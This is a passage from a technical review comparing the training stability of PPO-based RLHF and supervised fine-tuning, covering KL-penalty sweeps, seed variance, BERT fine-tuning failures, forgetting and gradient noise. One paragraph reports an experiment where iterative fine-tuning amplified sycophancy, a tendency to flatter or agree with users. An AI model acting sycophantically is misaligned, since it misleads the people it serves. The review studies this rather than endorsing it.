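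The scoring rule also makes these sweeps a poor test of collapse, because a run that reaches a high reward and then collapses is still scored at its peak. A low score does show that the run never did well within the KL range.

### The KL coefficient

In several studies, PPO failed when the KL penalty coefficient β was below some threshold. Mukobi et al. tested ten values of β, kept every other setting from their best PPO run, and averaged the rewards over 400 answers from the end of training.

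| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

For comparison, LLaMA-7B averaged −2.73 on the team's test prompts before any of this training. Individual answers from their PPO model had scores with a standard deviation of 1.76, which implies a standard error of about 0.09 for an average of 400 scores. Chance in the sampling of answers could therefore explain the small differences among the four largest values of β, but not the improvement of 0.92 between 0.1 and 0.2. Other seeds might still shift the β at which the improvement begins.

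Perfect optimisation would produce the opposite pattern, with the highest reward at β = 0, because a weaker penalty leaves the policy freer to pursue reward. SuperHF did reach its highest reward without a penalty, although its answers became very similar to one another. The model could therefore produce higher-scoring answers, but PPO did not find them with a weak penalty. Mukobi and colleagues attribute PPO's low rewards to unstable training.

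In the TL;DR sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO's gain fell even more sharply, from 0.163 to 0.011, when β was reduced from 0.007 to 0.005 with the other listed settings unchanged. The three runs with the smallest β were the three worst in the sweep. In *SALSA* (2024), which proposes replacing the reference model with an average of two SFT models, PPO worked best at β = 0.2 and produced gibberish at β = 0.01.

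The β at which training fails varies widely between these experiments. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 for Mukobi's team, just below 0.05 for Lin's, and between 0.005 and 0.007 in the TL;DR sweep. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing training methods with simulated human feedback, chose 0.02 for a reward model trained on human judgments and 0.002 for one trained on simulated judgments. The paper notes that the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops. A published β is therefore of little use to a team with a different reward model, unless both teams rescale their rewards in the same way.

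The best β can also be close to values that make runs fail. This was true for Lin's team, whose best β was 0.05, and in the TL;DR sweep, where the best runs used 0.01 or 0.007. A team that tunes β for the highest reward will tend to choose a value in this range, where a small change in the reward model or the data could make the next run fail.

### Reusing settings on other models

The number of runs a team needs depends heavily on whether good settings carry over from one model to another. They did not in *SALSA*, which used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for two 7-billion-parameter models but 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of that, for the smaller Gemma-2B.

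Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) tested this more directly in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They paired each of five models (70 to 410 million parameters) with each of three text collections (children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia), and trained all 15 pairings with SFT and then PPO. They used the same PPO learning rate, batch size and clip range throughout, and changed only the size of the LoRA adapters with the model.

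All 15 PPO runs finished without collapsing, but only three raised reward over the SFT model by a statistically significant amount. One lowered it significantly, and the other 11 showed no clear change. With the same settings, Pythia-410M had both the largest gain in reward, 1.355 on the children's stories, and the largest drop, 1.043 on Wikipedia.

Haque's team suggest that PPO needs a fluent starting model. They measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the seven pairings with an SFT perplexity above 20, PPO raised the reward by at most 0.044. Five of the eight pairings below that threshold gained more than 0.2, and the other three gained nothing. Fluency may therefore be necessary at these model sizes, but it did not guarantee a gain.

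To keep these runs stable, the code rescaled and capped the rewards, skipped any minibatch in which the probability ratios averaged more than 5, and restored the previous weights whenever a value became invalid. Training lasted only 250 steps. When the team trained the smallest model without these safeguards or a reference model, the run failed on its first minibatch. The team reports that training remained stable across the learning rates and clip ranges they tested, but gives no figures for those tests. Each pairing had only one run, and the significance tests measure variation between prompts rather than between seeds.

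### Variation between seeds

Mukobi's team repeated their best PPO and SuperHF settings with 20 random seeds each. Both methods improved the average score, and the 95% confidence intervals around the two averages were about equally wide. So although PPO had failed in most of the sweep, it was about as repeatable as SuperHF with good settings.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out an occasional failure. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and with 20 runs it extends a little less than half a standard deviation in each direction, so individual runs vary more than it suggests. Even if all 20 runs succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If there were only five runs and all succeeded, it could be as high as 45%.

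Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested PPO and GRPO, but not DPO, with five seeds. They measured the area under the curve of reward gain against KL divergence, so a higher number means more reward across the range of KL divergence. The last two columns compare the variation across seeds with the variation in their sweeps.

| Task | Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 45 | Seed 46 | Lowest as share of highest: seeds | Lowest as share of highest: settings |
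|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | PPO | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 94% | 44% |
| | GRPO | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 90% | 89% |
| TL;DR | PPO | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 71% | 5% |
| | GRPO | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 65% | 62% |

PPO varied slightly less between seeds than GRPO did. Changing the settings affected PPO far more than changing the seed, while for GRPO the two made about as much difference. The two columns use different measures, the area under a curve and the highest point on it, so small differences between them mean little. The gaps for PPO are probably too large to be explained by the different measures.

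Seed 42 gave the lowest result in all four rows. If the seeds were interchangeable, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The runs with that seed may have shared a disadvantage, such as an unlucky order of prompts. Without those runs, PPO's results on TL;DR range only from 2.2 to 2.4.

Other studies provide less evidence on seeds. Huang and colleagues repeated their summarization experiments with four seeds, and Lin's team used three because the reward level was unstable.

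None of these tests measures how much results vary between seeds at poor settings or at settings close to failure. Variation could be much larger there, because chance might decide whether a run collapses. With one run per combination in the sweeps, a setting that fails half the time would look good or bad depending on the seed, so some of the apparent sensitivity to settings may be variation between seeds.

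### The missing comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The sweeps described here compare PPO with GRPO, DPO, or fine-tuning on the model's own best answers, as in SuperHF, but none includes ordinary SFT on a fixed set of examples. SuperHF uses a reward model and fresh samples from the policy, as PPO does, but updates the model with a supervised loss. Its much lower failure rate suggests that much of the difficulty with PPO comes from how it updates the model, or from the code that implements it. That result doesn't show how ordinary SFT would behave across an equally wide range of settings.

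Some studies train models with both SFT and PPO, but for a different purpose. *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the two on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The researchers tried PPO batch sizes of 4, 8, 12 and 16 on each task and selected the best, but used a batch size of 24 for all SFT training. This gave PPO more chances to find a good score, and the comparison doesn't show how much the SFT results would have changed with other batch sizes.

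*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) comes closer to a matched test. It compares supervised training, PPO and a PPO variant called NLPO on the same text-generation tasks, and averages the results over several seeds. It also applies PPO to models that have already had supervised training, as RLHF does. However, some of its rewards are automatic measures such as BLEU rather than models of human preferences. Averages over seeds can show which method scores higher, but not how much its individual runs differ or how it responds to a change in learning rate.

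A matched test of PPO and SFT would start from each method's best settings, change the learning rate and batch size by the same factors in both, and repeat every combination with several seeds. It would also need a common measure of quality, such as human ratings of the answers, because SFT does not train the model to raise the reward score.

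## How stable is supervised fine-tuning itself?

The PPO sweeps don't include SFT, but researchers have tested SFT separately, first on small text classifiers around 2020 and more recently on chatbots. SFT can also fail outright, though mostly under conditions developers can avoid. More often, it fails in ways that are harder to notice, because a model may do well on its new task while losing skills it had before.

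### Failed runs with BERT

SFT had a reputation for instability before chatbots became common. The reputation came from fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 Google language model used mainly to classify text. To adapt BERT to a task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, researchers added a small output layer with random initial weights and trained the whole model on labelled examples.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned a 340-million-parameter BERT 2,100 times on four datasets. They changed only two random seeds, one for the new layer's initial weights and one for the order of the examples. On the three small datasets (2,500 to 8,600 examples), some runs did about as badly as always guessing the most common label. A perfect score was 1, and the standard deviation of the scores was 0.06 to 0.10 on these datasets but only 0.003 on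 the fourth, which had 67,000 examples.

The two seeds mattered about equally, even though one of them set only the starting weights of the new layer, which held 0.0006% of all the weights. Dodge's team recommended starting many runs and stopping the weak ones early. On one dataset, when there was enough computing power for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of training.

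Earlier papers had attributed the instability of fine-tuning to small datasets. To test this, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained on each with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many updates as on the full datasets, only one of the 75 runs failed, so the number of updates mattered more than the number of examples.

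Mosbach and colleagues rejected another popular explanation, that BERT failed because it forgot what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the forgetting was a result of the failure. The failed models had lost some language ability, but they had never learned the new task either. Their training loss had stayed near 0.69, the value for guessing between two answers.

In failed runs, the gradients in BERT's lower layers almost vanished early in training. The standard recipe made this more likely by leaving out a part of the Adam optimizer called bias correction, which reduces the learning rate $\alpha$ at the start. With Adam's usual constants, the rate at update $t$ becomes

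$$\alpha_t=\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}.$$

Adam's bias correction multiplies the learning rate by 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. Three epochs on the smallest dataset, RTE, take about 470 updates, and the factor is still 0.61 at the end. Without the correction, every update in such a run was larger than the standard Adam algorithm prescribes.

Mosbach's team restored the correction, kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table shows the results over 25 seeds, where 100 is a perfect score.

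| Dataset | Standard recipe: mean | Standard recipe: standard deviation | Revised recipe: mean | Revised recipe: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The standard recipe's average score on RTE was below 53, the score a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Its standard deviation was probably modest only because so many runs failed in the same way.

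Most of this does not carry over to chatbots. SFT on a language model reuses the existing output layer, so there is usually no new random layer to train, and common versions of Adam now include bias correction. But the order of the examples is still random, and a very small dataset still gives few updates.

### Learning rate and batch size in larger models

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 runs for the company Baseten. They trained nine models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) for one epoch on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks. For LoRA, they varied the learning rate 100-fold and the batch size from 8 to 64. For full fine-tuning, they varied the learning rate about 33-fold and used batch sizes of 16 and 64.

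In 970 of the runs (96%), the model's validation loss (its loss on held-out examples) was lower after training than before. The other 38 runs all used LoRA at the highest learning rate, 3 × 10⁻³. They made up about a quarter of the 144 runs at that rate and included all 16 with Llama-3.1-8B. Another 24 runs finished with a lower loss than the starting model but well above their own lowest loss.

SFT therefore has a failure threshold too, and it can be close to the best setting. The best LoRA learning rate was about 10⁻³, a third of the rate at which runs failed. But unlike with PPO's KL coefficient, the same value worked almost everywhere. Using 10⁻³ for every model, dataset and batch size raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately, an increase that makes the correct tokens about 1% less probable on average. A rate of 10⁻³ was also the best tested in 13 of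 16 cases on a 30-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Other choices can narrow this margin. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻³ throughout training instead of gradually lowering it, the loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 above its lowest point. Even an increase of 1.7 makes the correct tokens about five times less probable. The optimizer also matters. With AdamW, the loss stayed nearly flat across the range of learning rates they tested, but with Muon, a newer optimizer, it rose quickly when the learning rate exceeded the best value.

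The 96% success rate is not directly comparable with the 15% of PPO runs that raised the reward in the *SuperHF* sweep, because the two figures come from different models, hyperparameter ranges and measures of success. Baseten's data were also unusually clean, because a model had revised each example answer until it passed the customer's evaluation.

Much larger batches can hurt performance. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), batch size was the most influential setting when fine-tuning two models on about 75,000 coding examples. One model's scores were stable with batches of 64 to 256 and dropped only slightly with batches above 1,024. The other, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did much worse with batches above 512 or learning rates below 10⁻⁶. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its subnetworks, or experts. The survey attributes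 the drop to how the model distributes tokens among these experts. A simpler explanation is too little training, since three epochs with batches of 512 give only about 440 updates.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, describe SFT as "very sensitive" to the learning rate. They studied how the best rate changes with $k$ when only the last $k$ blocks (layers) of a model are trained. The best rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/k$ when weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, but to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with 16-bit numbers, because rounding discards many small updates. For all 32 blocks of a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, these rules gave a rate of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit weights and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 16-bit weights. At these rates, both versions solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A published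 SFT learning rate may therefore be wrong by a factor of eight for a team that stores its weights differently.

Sensitivity to the learning rate also depends on the metric. In the same experiments, training loss had a clear minimum at some learning rate, however many blocks were trainable. But with fewer than 16 trainable blocks, scores on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, barely changed over several doublings of the learning rate, so the rate with the best score could differ from the rate with the lowest loss by chance alone. With 16 or all 32 blocks trainable, the scores also had a clear peak.

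### Variation between seeds

There is less evidence on how much SFT results vary between seeds in current models. O'Neill and colleagues kept the seeds fixed. Chen's team used one seed for most runs, though the best learning rate for the last block stayed the same when they tried other seeds.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, repeated runs with new seeds, but in an unusual setting. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, by fine-tuning it on a few examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's answers, another copy on the second model's answers, and so on. Another model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted the trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth round or later.

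The trait usually stayed the same or faded, and the exceptions were fragile. Optimism grew with 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 initial examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. When Roe's team kept the first model and changed only the later seeds, none of ten repeats reproduced the growth in optimism. Five of ten reproduced the growth in sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. When the team also retrained the first model, no repeat reproduced the growth.

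These runs used only a few dozen examples, and small differences could build up over several rounds, so they are weak evidence about a single SFT run on thousands of examples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, another trait stayed roughly constant. This fits the BERT results, where seeds mattered much more on small datasets.

### When validation loss and answer quality disagree

Developers often choose between SFT runs by their validation loss. This works when the runs differ only in learning rate and batch size. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the answers from 220 runs on two 8-billion-parameter models, and lower loss generally went with higher grades. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement), depending on the model and on whether they used LoRA.

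The loss was a misleading guide to answer quality when the number of epochs varied. With 5,000 examples, it was lowest after about two epochs and then rose until the eighth in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. By this measure the models were overfitting, yet their graded answers stayed as good or improved. One possible explanation is that extra epochs make a model overconfident. The loss rises steeply when the model gives the reference token a very low probability, even if the answer it writes is still good.

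Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that grades on the trained task don't measure. O'Neill's team also used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.78 before training. After full fine-tuning on customer-support examples, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases, and using LoRA did not prevent this. Eight epochs of training on any one of the four tasks also lowered the average scores on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44.

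More epochs did not help, but replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered the validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

### Forgetting compared with reinforcement learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested in *RL's Razor* whether reinforcement learning causes less of this damage. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using SFT or GRPO. The SFT answers for mathematics and science came from stronger models. GRPO received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks.

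With GRPO, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics. On the science task, SFT had the same trade-off between new and old skills in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

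On-policy training keeps this distance small because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. Suppose that $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)R(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')R(y')}.$$

Restricting $\pi_0$ to its correct answers and renormalizing gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi_0$ among those that contain only correct answers. If the model is already right 25% of the time, this divergence is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.4. Learning to always give one particular answer that had a probability of one in a million would require a divergence of about 13.8. SFT may require a change this large when a person or another model wrote the answers.

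The image experiment supports this explanation. The network had to identify whether a digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same parity. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused roughly as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning had. Forgetting therefore depends on the answers in the training data and is not an unavoidable effect of the SFT loss.

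These results do not show that PPO-based RLHF forgets less than SFT. Shenfeld's team used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, not PPO with a reward model. In InstructGPT, PPO caused some forgetting despite the KL penalty.

Of the three kinds of stability, SFT does best at avoiding collapse, as long as the learning rate stays within the usual range. It is also fairly tolerant of different learning rates, at least with AdamW and a few thousand clean examples, but it has not shown the same tolerance for different numbers of epochs. Its seed variance in current models is largely unknown. A run that looks stable may also have damaged the model's older skills, which a team can miss if it checks only the validation loss or the new task.

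## Why is the RLHF gradient noisier than the supervised one?

SFT and PPO can train the same network with the same optimizer, so much of the difference in their stability must come from the gradients. For a fixed model, an SFT gradient varies only with the examples in the batch, while an RLHF gradient also varies with the answers the policy samples. This extra noise can be several times larger than the signal.

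### The gradient for a single token

The last layer of a language model produces a number for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, called a logit and written $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and its derivative has a simple form:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_k}=\mathbf{1}[k=a]-p_k.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[k=a]$ is 1 if $k$ is token $a$ and 0 otherwise. A gradient step that makes token $a$ more likely therefore raises its logit in proportion to $1-p_a$ and lowers the logit of every other token $k$ in proportion to $p_k$.

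SFT always does this for the target token $y$. A policy-gradient method samples a token $a$ from the model's own probabilities and multiplies the same expression by the advantage $\hat{A}_a$:

$$g_k^{\text{SFT}}=\mathbf{1}[k=y]-p_k,\qquad\qquad g_k^{\text{PG}}=\hat{A}_a\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-p_k\big),\quad a\sim p.$$

Both formulas give the direction of improvement. The second also describes PPO's first gradient step on each batch, when the probability ratios still equal 1.

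Suppose that token $j$ earns reward $r_j$ and that the advantage is simply this reward. Averaging the policy gradient over all the tokens that the model might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_k^{\text{PG}}\big]=p_k\,(r_k-\bar{r}),\qquad \bar{r}=\sum_j p_j r_j.$$

If the target token has a reward of 1 and every other token has 0, this average equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $p_y$, the model's current probability of sampling the target. It therefore points in the same direction as the SFT gradient but is smaller when the model is less likely to sample the target.

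*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that SFT's constant coefficient of 1 also adds variance, because examples the model has mastered get the same coefficient as ones it can't solve. But the factor $1-p_y$ already makes the gradient small for mastered tokens. The factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99.

### A worked example with two tokens

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. If the model samples the first token, the gradient on the first logit is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If it samples the second, the gradient is 0. The table shows the gradients after both rewards rise by 9, and after the code then subtracts a baseline, a fixed number that stands for the expected reward.

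| Rewards | Baseline | Gradient if first token sampled | Gradient if second token sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 9 | None | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 10 and 9 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the first token as its target, SFT gives a gradient of 0.5 every time.

Adding 9 to both rewards doesn't change which token is better, and the mean gradient stays at 0.25, but the gradient's standard deviation grows to 19 times the mean. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient as the size of its mean divided by its standard deviation. Here that ratio falls from 1 to 1/19, or about 0.05. Averaging over $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so bringing the ratio back to 1 would take $19^2 = 361$ samples.

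The baseline of 9.5 removes all the noise only because the two tokens are equally likely. Suppose instead that the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the rewards are 1 and 0. Without a baseline, the gradient has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 raises the standard deviation to 0.24, although *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this the baseline that minimises variance. A baseline of 0.1 would remove all the noise. The expected reward is still much better than no baseline when the scores have an arbitrary offset, as a reward model's do. With rewards of 10 and 9 and no baseline, the standard deviation would be 2.73.

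When the policy gives the best answer a probability of 0.99 and the baseline is the expected reward, the noise is about ten times the signal. The gradient therefore gets relatively noisier as the policy converges on the best answer. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a similar pattern in control systems. The noise typically grew relative to the signal near an optimum, and in some cases it grew large enough that it could make the policy collapse.

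### One score for a whole answer

SFT has a target for every token, while the reward model scores only the whole answer, which adds noise to the gradient. Suppose the answer in the example had 100 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options. Only one of these choices affects the reward, which is 1 or 0, and the baseline is 0.5. The gradient for the decisive token is 0.25 every time. For each of the other 99, it is 0.25 or −0.25 at random, depending on whether the token appeared in a good answer or a bad one. Together, these random gradients have a typical size of about 2.5, ten times the signal. The policy would have to generate about 100 answers before averaging reduced the noise to the size of the signal. In SFT on a 100-token example, every token's gradient would have a definite direction.

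*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematical reasoning. A correct step gets a negative signal if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong, and a wrong step gets a positive one if the model later corrects course and reaches the right answer.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that supervised learning provides an amount of information roughly proportional to the number of tokens in an answer, while a policy gradient provides a roughly constant amount per answer. For answers with thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning would absorb about 1,000 times less information per token.

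The company tested one consequence of this. It trained on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that is 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable weights, which should be more than enough to store them. This adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, whereas small adapters fell behind in SFT on large datasets as they ran out of capacity.

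The result supports the claim that reinforcement learning gets little information from each answer, but the experiment didn't measure gradient noise. One bit per answer is also only an estimate. A pass-or-fail reward carries less than half a bit if the model passes 90% of the time, while a reward model's graded score can carry more than one bit.

Wang's team tested the role of noise more directly. They trained models with rewards for correct answers, using GRPO and similar methods, and fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training. The typical $R^2$ was about 0.8 (1 is a perfect line), compared with about 0.4 for SFT. When they added random noise to the SFT signal token by token, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.426 to 0.582, but beyond some level, more noise lowered it again.

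Noise may therefore explain part of the difference in how the two methods move a model's weights. Surprisingly, though, the noisier training followed the straighter path. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random parts of the updates largely cancel over many steps, leaving a steady drift toward the most common successful patterns. If so, noisy gradients don't make a run erratic by themselves, and they cause failure only in combination with some other factor.

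### Training data that change with the policy

Feedback can be one reason the RLHF gradient is noisier. PPO trains on answers sampled from the policy, so a bad update changes the next batch, whereas in SFT the next batch of examples stays the same.

The formulas above show how differently the two methods respond. Suppose that a bad update lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.01:

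| Probability of the correct token | SFT gradient on its logit | Mean policy gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT now pushes the token back up about twice as hard as before. The policy gradient pushes it up only about 1/25 as hard as before, and the policy samples the correct token only once in 100 attempts. This fits the HalfCheetah experiment described earlier, in which PPO never recovered from ten steps at a high learning rate. The same feedback also speeds up improvement, because the gradient pushes a good answer up harder as the policy samples it more often. A run can therefore stay flat for a long time and then improve quickly.

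Feedback also changes answer length in mathematical training. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. After about 100 steps, the average answer jumped from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The gradient kept growing, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. They interpret the larger gradients as growing noise, because the true signal should shrink as a model fits its training problems. Numerical errors in the training software also grew during this run, so changing data were probably not the only cause.

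Practitioners deal with this risk partly by taking smaller steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists changing data and high gradient variance among the main differences between reinforcement learning and SFT, and gives learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller for reinforcement learning. A smaller rate isn't always necessary, since Huang and colleagues used the same one for SFT and reinforcement learning in their summarization runs.

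### Negative advantages

SFT always makes its target tokens more likely, but PPO makes a sampled token less likely when its advantage is negative. With an accurate baseline, the advantages average about zero, so negative ones are common even if most answers are good.

Repeated updates behave differently depending on the sign of the advantage. A sampled token with probability $p$ contributes $-\hat{A}\log p$ to the loss. When the advantage is positive, this contribution can't fall below zero, and the push on the token's logit, $\hat{A}(1-p)$, fades as $p$ approaches 1. When the advantage is negative, the contribution goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0, and the push gets stronger. With an advantage of −1, its size grows from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The probability removed from the token goes mostly to other tokens that are already likely, whether or not they are good.

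Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this problem comes from reusing old samples, which keep an answer in the data after the policy has learned to avoid it. When the samples are fully on-policy, an unlikely answer rarely appears in the data, so training rarely pushes its probability down further.

They tested this with Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They sampled 16 answers to each problem from the starting model, gave each answer a reward of 1 or −1, and trained on this fixed collection without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were degenerate. PPO made little progress because most answers soon moved outside its clip range. PPO normally reuses a batch for only a few updates, so this test was much harsher than standard RLHF.

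Leaving out the wrong answers made training stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with Le Roux's method, which used them and reduced their weight as they became unlikely. That method worked best when correct answers made up only 10–20% of the effective data. Developers therefore have good reason to keep negative examples despite the risk to stability.

More recent studies of GRPO disagree about which negative tokens harm training. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that unlikely tokens have disproportionately large gradients, as the factor $1-p$ implies, and that reducing their influence improved results. *BAPO* (2025) adds that negative samples outnumber positive ones early in training, partly because models write longer answers to hard problems. It warns that gradients can explode when unlikely negative tokens accumulate.

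*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examined tokens with negative advantages whose probability had dropped to a tiny fraction, such as a ten-thousandth, of its value at sampling. These tokens were an early sign of collapse, but most of the damage came from the tokens after them in the same answer. The policy had become very unlikely to reach those later tokens, but the algorithm kept training on them without accounting for that change.

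Simply suppressing these updates can also cause problems. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), tighter clipping reduced the number of extreme negative tokens but did not make training more stable. Restricting unlikely negative tokens raised the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and led to collapse. Pushing down an unlikely token concentrates probability on the likely ones, so removing these pushes leaves the distribution flatter. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same effect on entropy and concluded that the balance between positive and negative advantages matters more than their absolute size. Developers therefore have to tune this balance too, because a run can fail with either too many negative updates or too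 few.

### When all answers score alike

The average gradient, $p_k(r_k-\bar{r})$, is zero if every token the policy might sample earns the same reward, even if that reward is very low. SFT doesn't have this problem, because it strongly raises the probability of the target token even when the token is unlikely.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for whole answers. If $V(x)$ is the expected reward for prompt $x$ and $\sigma_r(x)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's answers to it, then

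$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,T\,\gamma\,\sigma_r(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Reducing the spread of rewards by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 100. The same bound applies to PPO at the start of each iteration. Adam doesn't fix this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing to it.

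Experiments on seven text-generation datasets compared PPO with SFT, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. On three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the pretrained model often continued the passage it was given instead of answering a question about it. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO but only 0.05 for SFT. PPO did worse relative to SFT on datasets where more prompts had a small spread.

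Poor sampling could also explain these results, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, Razin's team used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the average gradient exactly. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward, but reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples with a small initial spread in reward, because the average gradient was too small, not because it was noisy.

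Changing the hyperparameters didn't help on NarrativeQA. The average training reward was 0.101 with the default settings and fell to 0.012 with a learning rate ten times higher. Higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus also lowered it. Running SFT first raised the final reward to 0.537. Even after a short SFT phase, with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

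Standard RLHF already includes this remedy, because PPO starts from an SFT model. Razin and colleagues used small models and did not train on rewards learned from human feedback, so their results are weak evidence of how often gradients vanish when training a chatbot. But the results help explain why PPO depends so heavily on its starting point.

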